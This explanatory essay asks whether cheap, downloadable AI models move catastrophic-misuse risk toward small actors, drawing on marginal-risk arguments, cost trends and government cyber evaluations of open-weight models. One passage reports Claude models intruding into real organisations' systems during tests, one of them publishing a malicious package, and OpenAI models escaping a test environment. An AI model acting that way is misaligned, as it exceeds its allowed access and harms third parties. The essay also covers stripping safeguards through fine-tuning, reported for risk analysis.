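# Do cheap, capable AI models shift the risk of catastrophic misuse from large developers to small actors?

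## What it would mean for the risk to shift

Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using an AI model to cause mass deaths or to bring down systems that a society depends on, such as its power supply or hospitals. When only a few companies could offer a model capable enough to help, preventing such misuse depended mostly on what those companies did. These incumbents, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, still train the most capable models and sell access to them. But a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper to run, and other developers now publish strong models that anyone can download. The risk may therefore be shifting from the incumbents and their customers to people whom no company monitors.

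Someone who wants an AI agent (a model that uses tools and carries out long tasks with little supervision) to do most of the work of breaking into company computer systems would ordinarily use an account with an incumbent developer. The model then runs on the developer's computers, and every request passes through them. The developer's safeguards can include training the model to refuse, filtering what goes in and comes out, checking who the customer is, watching for suspicious patterns and closing the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one operator whose ten rented servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Safeguards do not always work in time, and someone in the same criminal circle ran attacks for about three weeks on a stolen key to an AI service. But Anthropic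 could see the activity and cut it off.

If the same person instead downloads a model and runs it on their own sufficiently powerful machine, nobody else sees the requests, and there is no account to close. The download contains the model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run, change and pass on, while outsiders can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or an approved host's. Running a trained model of either kind is called inference, and sellers usually quote its price per million tokens, or pieces of text.

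Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a website can take a model down, which deters casual users, but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

In practice, the contrast between open-weight and closed models is less sharp. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that people also run open-weight models on rented cloud computers or through specialised hosting companies, and those hosts know which models they are serving and could do some monitoring. The safeguards on closed models can also be removed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples,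 costing less than 20 cents, undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service.

Misuse also requires someone who intends harm. In an alignment assessment of September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, a model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nobody intended these intrusions, which were accidents with the developers'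 own models. Counting them as misuse would make large developers' share of the risk look bigger, because they hold the strongest unreleased models, regardless of how misuse itself was changing.

### Three things that could be shifting

The term "small players" is often used for two very different groups. An entrant is a newer or less well-funded developer that trains, adapts or hosts capable models, though it may still be worth billions. A small actor is a person, criminal group or small organisation that uses a model it could not have trained. A rule that requires tests before release can bind an entrant but does not directly affect a small actor.

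*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, sorts the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tricks, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can rework a model thoroughly, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to a model developer's. The guide places the risk from the largest models mainly with well-resourced actors, because these models need so much computing power and expertise. But if even one capable team removes the safeguards and republishes the model, ordinary users can download that version.

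With the groups apart, "the risk is shifting to small actors" can still mean several things.

A shift in risk can mean that more people are able to do serious harm. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report gives evidence of this: a politically motivated hacker with stolen keys and several unconnected criminals each kept up campaigns against many victims, which would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. All of them used Claude, a closed model, so the ability to do harm can spread to small actors even without open-weight models.

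It can also mean that attackers switch from one developer's models to another's. A criminal who replaces Claude with an equally capable downloaded model may do exactly the same damage. Using an open-weight model also doesn't imply that the attacker is a small actor, since a state intelligence service can download one as easily as a teenager can and has the staff to get more out of it.

A shift in risk can also mean that the power to prevent harm has passed from developers to others. The developer of a closed model keeps that power for as long as it runs the service. The developer of an open-weight model has most of its power before release, when it can still filter the training data, test the model, delay it or withhold it. After release, prevention falls largely to others, including websites that host copies, firms that rent out computers, makers of the software under attack, companies that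 screen orders for synthetic DNA, and the police.

Gomes argues that incumbents and governments can cause this last change themselves if they shut people out of supervised services without offering a supervised alternative, because use then moves to places that nobody can audit. Gomes's evidence is about smuggled chips, the spread of software for running models at home, and employees using chatbots that their firms had banned. None of it concerns attackers, so the mechanism is plausible for misuse but still needs to be demonstrated.

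### Counting successful attacks

A little arithmetic keeps these meanings apart. For any group of attackers using one kind of model:

successful attacks = number who try × chance of success × (1 − chance of being stopped)

Here "chance of success" means the chance that an attempt would work if nobody interfered with the use of the model, so it already accounts for the target's own defences. "Being stopped" means being stopped by safeguards on the model. All the figures that follow are invented.

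Suppose 1,000 people each attempt one attack with a closed model, and another 1,000 each attempt one with a weaker open-weight model. The closed model's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, and the rest have a 5% chance of success, so 5 attacks succeed (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05). Attempts with the open-weight model have only a 3% chance of success, but none are stopped, so 30 succeed (1,000 × 0.03). The weaker model therefore accounts for 30 of the 35 successful attacks, or 86%.

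Then the closed model improves, and an attacker's chance of success with it rises to 20%. Its successful attacks go from 5 to 20, and the total goes from 35 to 50. The open-weight model's share falls to 60%, although it still accounts for 30 successful attacks. Someone who looked only at the share would conclude that the open-weight problem was shrinking. The last row of the table returns to the starting figures and moves half of the closed model's attackers to the open-weight model, a shift we would expect after a clampdown if Gomes's argument is right.

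| Invented case | Successes, closed model | Successes, open-weight model | Total | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5 | 30 | 35 | 86% |
| Closed model's chance of success rises to 20% | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Starting figures, but 500 attackers change over | 2.5 | 45 | 47.5 | 95% |

The second and third cases end with nearly the same total, even though their shares moved in opposite directions. Shares measure where attacks come from, so we cannot use them to determine whether the world has become more dangerous.

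A count of successful attacks is also a poor guide to who can prevent them, because it leaves out the attacks that were prevented. In the starting case, 50 attacks using the closed model would have succeeded without safeguards, and the safeguards prevented 45 of them. After the improvement, 200 would have succeeded and the safeguards prevent 180, so the incumbent's vigilance matters four times as much as before.

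Attacks also differ in severity, and multiplying the number of successes by the average harm of each gives the expected harm. Suppose that, in the starting case, a success with the stronger closed model does ten times as much damage as one with the open-weight model. The closed model then causes 50 units of harm and the open-weight model 30, so the open-weight model accounts for 38% of the harm despite causing 86% of the successful attacks. For catastrophic misuse, severity can outweigh the other factors. A thousand thefts of customer records do less harm than one pandemic, so a model that doesn't increase the number of ordinary crimes could still matter a great deal if it made a rare, catastrophic attack more likely to succeed.

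In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did a more careful version of this sum for nine kinds of cyberattack. They used the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They started from a baseline with little or no AI, then estimated the uplift, meaning how much a model's help improves attackers' performance. The AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine. No single factor drove the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, which counts against the assumption that small actors must gain the most.

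Nine security experts estimated the uplift for one of the scenarios, and language models playing experts estimated it for the others. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as how many people would try, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but the disagreement shows that the number of people who would try is the least certain figure in the formula. It is also the figure that cheap, downloadable models are most likely to change.

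Falling costs affect more than one term, because they let more people afford a given capability (the access effect) and let the biggest spenders buy more capability (the performance effect). The gap between the two chances of success depends on the lag, which is the time open-weight models take to reach a level that closed models have already reached.

### The marginal-risk test

The marginal risk of publishing an open-weight model is the number of successful attacks it adds to those its users would have managed without it. In the example, the model's users succeeded 30 times. If they would otherwise have used older hacking tools and succeeded 1% of the time, they would have had 10 successes, so publication added 20. If they would all have used the closed service instead, with its 5% chance of success and its safeguards, they would have had 5, so publication added 25. The marginal risk therefore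 depends on what we assume the users would have done without the model.

Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a test with six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources; describes the risk without open models; describes the existing defences; looks for evidence of the risk that open models add; asks how easily defenders could adapt; and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied the test to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

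They also applied the test to two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because such tools had existed for years, defenders used them too, and there was no known case of an attacker succeeding at this with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because users could tune an open model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop, and existing defences were weak. They made the cybersecurity judgment in February 2024, when open models were at the level of Llama 2. It also relied on defenders continuing to have better access to the best tools than attackers, which needs checking again with every strong release.

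Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the test does not compare risks with benefits, so it cannot determine whether to release a model, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

A more damaging objection is that small increases in risk add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this a "boiling frog" scenario. If each new model raised the risk by 5% over the models already available (another invented figure), every release would look tolerable, but fifteen releases would slightly more than double the risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes this problem to the choice of baseline. The fifteenth model adds very little risk compared with the most dangerous model already released, even though it is part of a large increase over a world without modern AI. Developers' safety frameworks, the published rules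 for testing dangerous capabilities and acting on the results, are inconsistent about which baseline applies.

The objection applies only to comparisons whose baseline moves. There is still good reason to compare: *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) observes that the absolute risk of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and depend so much on circumstances. But the paper also shows that the familiar defence "a model this dangerous is already out there" rests on several assumptions. A second model adds no misuse risk only if attackers know about the first, can switch to it without much trouble, and gain nothing from using the two together. According to the paper, the last condition is unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths. The formula above also leaves out combined use, because it assigns each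 attempt to a single model.

Tse and colleagues accept the point about accumulation, even though an open-weight developer helped to write their document. They recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. The timing of that check matters more for an open-weight developer than for an incumbent with a closed model, because the incumbent can tighten its safeguards when the total begins to look too high, whereas the fourteen models already published would stay in circulation.

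## How falling costs spread a capability, and why the largest spenders may stay ahead

A capable AI model is very expensive to train at first, but matching it is much cheaper a few years later. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) used a simple model to work out who gains from these savings.

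In their model, money becomes performance in two steps. Hardware turns dollars into calculations, which the field calls compute, and algorithms turn compute into performance, such as how accurately a language model predicts text. If i is the money invested, b the compute it buys and p the performance, then:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues call this combined function compute efficiency. Both parts have improved. The compute per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the compute needed to classify images halved every nine months thanks to better algorithms.

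The same improvement produces both the access effect and the performance effect. It lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which is the access effect, and it lets every developer, from the poorest to the richest, get more performance from a given investment, which is the performance effect.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and training efficiency triples every year. After three years, efficiency has improved 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), so the same capability costs about $3.7 million, and $100 million buys 27 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). But large developers have also been raising their budgets. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training costs at the frontier rise 3.5-fold a year. The last column of the table adds this growth in spending.

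| Years from now | Cost of today's $100 million capability | Effective compute from a fixed $100 million | Effective compute if the budget grows 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $33 million | 3 | 10.5 |
| 2 | $11 million | 9 | 110 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 27 | 1,158 |

Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer: large investors trying to advance the frontier, companies that spend a lot without trying to lead, and individuals or academics with very little compute. A model gains "Capability X" once it passes a certain level of performance. The large investors get there first, the middle group follows, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the large investors are well past that level and may have found a "Capability Y" that nobody else can reproduce.

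If a new capability is dangerous, the largest investors will usually encounter the danger before anyone else. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to watch the largest developers closely and to use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. They allow for exceptions, such as specialised biological models, which could be dangerous without needing a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

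Being ahead also helps only if the leader's models can protect people from weaker ones. In computer security, they might do this by finding flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt this would work in biology, because even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a somewhat less capable model.

### Does the gap close?

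Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will itself shrink, because each extra dollar of compute buys less than the one before. They start from a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text (lower is better). Loss falls as compute C grows, roughly along this curve:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. The rest, or avoidable loss, shrinks slowly. The 27-fold increase in the example above would cut it by only 40%.

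Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers who each start with a $1,000 training budget. One keeps that budget fixed, while the other raises it about 3.6-fold a year, in line with the historical growth of the largest training runs. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year), so effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. With these numbers, the gap between their models' losses is widest after a little over three years, when it equals 24% of the avoidable loss they both started with. It is still about 10% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty.

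So convergence takes a long time even in the paper that predicts it. An older estimate of how loss responds to compute would move the point at which the gap is widest from about three years to about ten. By year twenty, the large developer would be spending over $100 trillion on a single training run, roughly the output of the world economy. The argument depends less on this spending than it might seem. Gundlach and colleagues also modeled slower or no growth in investment after five years and found little change in the gap, because the extra spending was bringing so little improvement by then.

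The paper's real-world evidence is thin. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models overall. But when models were compared by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or even growing.

The two-developer comparison assumes that everyone benefits equally from new algorithms, but leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret, and some methods help mainly in very large models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes all three of the original paper's authors, cites evidence that much algorithmic progress helps mainly in very large models. It treats this as equivalent to faster growth in the leader's budget, which would not change the long-run result. The gap could still take considerably longer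 to close. In a hypothetical case where the small developer gained only 1.4-fold a year from algorithms instead of 2.8-fold, the gap after ten years would be about 34% of the starting avoidable loss instead of 10%.

Another objection is that efficiency leads people to spend more. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of running frontier models on standard tests was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the cost of reaching any given score was falling. Bigger models and longer reasoning more than offset the savings. The convergence argument already allows for rapid growth in training budgets, so this objection is stronger when applied to the cost of using a model, where someone on a fixed budget may be unable to pay for the long runs that get the best results.

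The disagreement comes largely from the choice of measure. Fogelson and colleagues proved that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100, but generally persists on measures without one. The exceptions are unlimited measures that grow more slowly than the double logarithm of compute, which rises by only 0.69 when compute is squared.

The same pair of models can fall on both sides of this line. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an attack consists of many steps that must all succeed, and a model's chance of error is the same at every step.

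| Period and model | Chance of error per step | Longest attack with a 50% chance of success | Chance of completing a 100-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, entrant's model | 2% | 34 steps | 13% |
| Early, incumbent's model | 1% | 69 steps | 37% |
| Later, entrant's model | 0.2% | 346 steps | 82% |
| Later, incumbent's model | 0.02% | 3,465 steps | 98% |

The incumbent's model could once handle attacks twice as long as the entrant's model could, and it can now handle attacks ten times as long, so its lead has grown. But someone whose attack needs only 100 steps now has an 82% chance of success with the entrant's model, and would gain rather little from using the better one.

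Chess has already gone this way. The best programs keep improving against each other, while an ordinary smartphone can beat the world champion.

The risk of misuse depends partly on whether the harm requires a fixed level of ability or an advantage over someone else. Fogelson and colleagues give reproducing a known software flaw and guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon as possible examples of a fixed level. A cheap model that reaches that level is just as dangerous even if a much better model exists elsewhere. By contrast, they suggest that more capability may keep helping an attacker reach more targets, move faster and adapt to active defenders. An attack on a hospital whose software nobody has updated for years looks like the fixed kind, while an attack on a bank that tests its systems with the latest models looks more like a race that the richer side may keep winning.

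Pilz and colleagues point out that a company with more computers can also run more copies of its model in defence, even when better training no longer helps much. Cheaper models let anyone with hardware run more copies on it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models.

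### Skipping the training bill

So far we have assumed that every actor must train its own model. On that assumption, if efficiency triples every year, a small actor with $1,000 would have to wait about ten and a half years for a capability that costs $100 million today.

Open weights can reduce that wait to the time it takes to download a file. Somebody else has paid for the training, so the small actor pays only for inference and setup, which may include fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. Pilz and colleagues recognised this as a major limitation of their basic model, and note that theft of the weights could also spread a capability.

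The access effect can therefore give criminals and individuals a capability they can't afford to train themselves, as long as one entrant that is willing to publish can afford to train it. In the worked example, far more companies could afford the capability at $3.7 million than at $100 million, and only one of them has to release it. The lag for small actors then depends on when an entrant can match the incumbents and what it does with the result, and much less on the small actors' own budgets.

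Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the wait further. It lets a smaller model imitate the reasoning of a larger one, which reduces the cost of both training and running the model.

### The price of a token and the price of a fixed ability

Once someone has published a model, the main continuing cost is inference. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of matching earlier leading models on six standard tests had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the price of matching GPT-4 fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024 Phi 4, a much smaller model, did better on the same questions for $0.12 per million tokens.

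The top of that range is a poor guide to future declines. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest declines were all recent and might not last. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* called the earlier figures less than ideal evidence because they left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate work before answering. Developers may also have tuned small models to the tests or trained them on the questions. The newer estimate is that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

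Gundlach and colleagues found the same range in their price study, using a more careful method. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a whole test by the price of those tokens, for prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Better algorithms accounted for about a 3-fold fall a year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition accounted for the rest. The rate of decline varied widely. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The price of a recent capability at the top of the range may therefore fall faster than average, though a trend measured over a year and a half can easily change.

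List prices within each class of model have fallen more slowly. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020. Prices for economy models halved every 1.1 years, or fell about 1.9-fold a year, while prices for flagship models showed almost no steady decline. These figures are compatible with a 5-fold to 10-fold fall in the price of a given capability because the models in each class improve. This year's economy model can do things that last year's could not, so its buyers gain even if the list price stays the same. Du attributes the lack of a steady decline in flagship prices to reasoning models, which cost on average 31.5 times as much as models without reasoning.

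### What a finished task costs

Somebody planning an attack cares about the cost of getting the job done, and token prices are only one part of that. If attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked:

cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

The price per token and the number of tokens a task takes can move in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to get about 27% of the problems right on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell roughly 3-fold over those eight months. Since the number of tokens fell more than 8-fold, each token must have become nearly three times as expensive. Anyone tracking only token prices would have thought this capability was getting more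 expensive.

Agents can be expensive to run even at a low price per token, because they read files, call tools, check results and try again, which can use a great many tokens on a long task. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in December 2025, examines this using a chart from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can handle. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled human, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate.

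At their cheapest, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would still fail half the time. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs rise as agents take on longer tasks.

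Those numbers are probably too high. Ord especially suspected the OpenAI figures, because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older, more expensive model. The method may also exaggerate the cost of an ordinary task. Ord divides the budget by the model's horizon, but the budget must also cover tasks longer than that, because successes on them help raise the horizon.

Despite both problems, a task at the edge of what a model can do may still be expensive even when tokens are cheap. But that doesn't tell us how long the task stays expensive. Replying to related work by Ord, Epoch AI objected that such comparisons include only models that were state of the art when they came out, which hides how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. If costs fell 10-fold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If costs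 fell 5-fold a year, it would still cost $2,000 after two years.

This suggests that well-funded attackers, including states and successful criminal groups, will tend to be the first able to direct an agent through a very long and difficult attack. Others should become able to afford the same attack over the following years. High prices are a weak barrier, however, when someone else is paying, and some of the criminals in Anthropic's misuse reports ran their campaigns on stolen API keys.

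### Running the largest models in private

Most published token prices come from companies that serve many customers. Someone who wants to hide their requests from everyone else needs their own machine, so their costs are quite different.

Capability spreads easily through small models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Developers make models easier to run on these cards by publishing compressed versions, which store each parameter with less precision. Gomes cites the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with compressed variants and official deployment instructions.

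A model that is a year behind on tests could be further behind in practice. Small models often learn by distillation, and Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on standard tests and seem more brittle on other tasks. Brittleness matters a lot in a long attack, where one mistake can undo all the earlier work. Models below a certain size probably also cannot be strong general agents, however well they are trained.

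The largest open-weight models are harder to run because they need more memory. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, would fill 500 gigabytes, whereas even a top gaming card holds about 32. Eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each would hold the model and leave some room for its working memory. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $576 a day, or a little over $17,000 a month. Buying the chips would cost much more at the start, but there would be no rental company that could notice misuse.

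A private user also pays for the machine when it is idle, while a hosting company keeps its machines busy by handling many customers' requests together. If the hypothetical model cost $1 per million tokens through a hosting company, an attacker using 100 million tokens a day would pay $100 a day there and $576 to run it privately. An attacker running dozens of agents at once would keep the machine busier, and the difference would shrink.

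Some of the efficiency gains make this difference larger. Many leading open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. This lowers the computation and therefore the price per token, but the whole model still has to be in memory. Gundlach and colleagues found that such models offered some of the best value among open-weight models at moderate and high cost. They also noted that the overhead of coordinating the parts makes these models less efficient at small scale.

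A criminal group with income from ransoms could pay $17,000 a month without much difficulty. A teenager probably couldn't, and would have to choose between running a smaller model at home and a large one on a hosting company's computers, where someone might be monitoring how it is used.

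## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking tests

Someone who can afford to run a large open-weight model still needs one that hacks well enough for their planned attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the best open-weight models did about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

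AISI tested two models from Chinese developers, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It treats the lag between open-weight and closed models as time for defenders to prepare with the help of the strongest closed models.

### Short tasks and long attacks

The study included 70 separate tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience in the field, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

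At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. AISI also ran a larger set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model matched the same closed ones.

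The rest of the study used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

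GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. This matched the result of Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking even when new. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

The lag was therefore longer for whole attacks than for single tasks, though the difference is less precise than it looks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 more than two months apart, so an open-weight model that falls just short of the newer one appears that much further behind. AISI also considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. An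 attacker might get around a planning problem by writing better software to direct the model, but that would not supply a missing skill.

Tests of a newer model suggest that open-weight models trail in large part because they are less persistent. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 did well on self-contained tasks and was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve any of the multi-stage attacks in its CyScenarioBench suite. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest suite, which requires finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the strongest closed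 models lead less in their knowledge of security than in their ability to recover from setbacks and finish what they start.

### What a cheap run buys

At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

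These prices cover a fixed number of tokens, however far the model gets. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

An attack that stalls halfway may be worth nothing, so the relevant measure is cost per success. Suppose a run with an expensive model costs $85 and succeeds half the time, for an average of $170 per success. A cheap model that costs $1.19 per run would average about $24 per success if it succeeded 5% of the time. At 0.5%, it would average $238, and the expensive model would be the better buy. If the cheap model cannot complete one of the steps at all, no number of attempts will help.

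On a real network, each failed run also risks alerting the victim, which the price doesn't reflect. An attacker who wants to get into one particular company may therefore not have 200 tries, while one who will accept any badly defended company can spread the attempts over many targets. An attacker could also use the cheap model for the early steps and pay for a better one only for steps the cheap one can't complete.

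### Against the newest closed models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2 with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on rented servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai appears to use for its customers.

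To combine scores from several tests, CAISI used item response theory, a method from the study of school exams that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's charts, a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task (odds of 1 to 9), a model 400 points stronger has a 53% chance (odds of 10 to 9). The scale gives each model a single score for hacking ability, which works badly for a model that is good at short tasks but poor at long attacks. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 on a simulated network, which may be why CAISI's estimate agrees with AISI's shorter figure.

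In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models that were only a little newer than Opus 4.6. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of the program and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. Both closed models dated from April 2026, about two months before GLM-5.2.

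Kimi K3 narrowed but did not close that gap. The British and American institutes tested it together in July, before Moonshot published the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench.

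| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2's score differs slightly from the 21% in CAISI's own assessment, so a gap of two or three points between reports means little. The zeros in the second row matter more. Neither open-weight model ever achieved full control (arbitrary code execution), which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

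K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the best two closed models finished it in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. K3's reliability is uncertain, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But even a 10% success rate would give an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

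K3 is expensive to run privately. Irregular says it has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as the hypothetical model that cost $576 a day. With the same compression and chip prices, K3 would need at least 18 chips and cost about $1,300 a day.

All these tests exaggerate what a model could do against a well-defended company. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers had deliberately left a path through them. This made the attack easier for every model, so it does not by itself bias the measured lag in either direction. The lag could be longer on real networks if avoiding detection requires reliability that open-weight models lack.

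However, AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate what the open-weight models can do, because it did not try to tune them or build special software to get the most out of them, as a determined attacker can. The US closed models also ran with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. The comparison with K3 is therefore about capability, and an ordinary customer would get less hacking help from the closed models than their scores suggest.

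### A short lag and a wide gap

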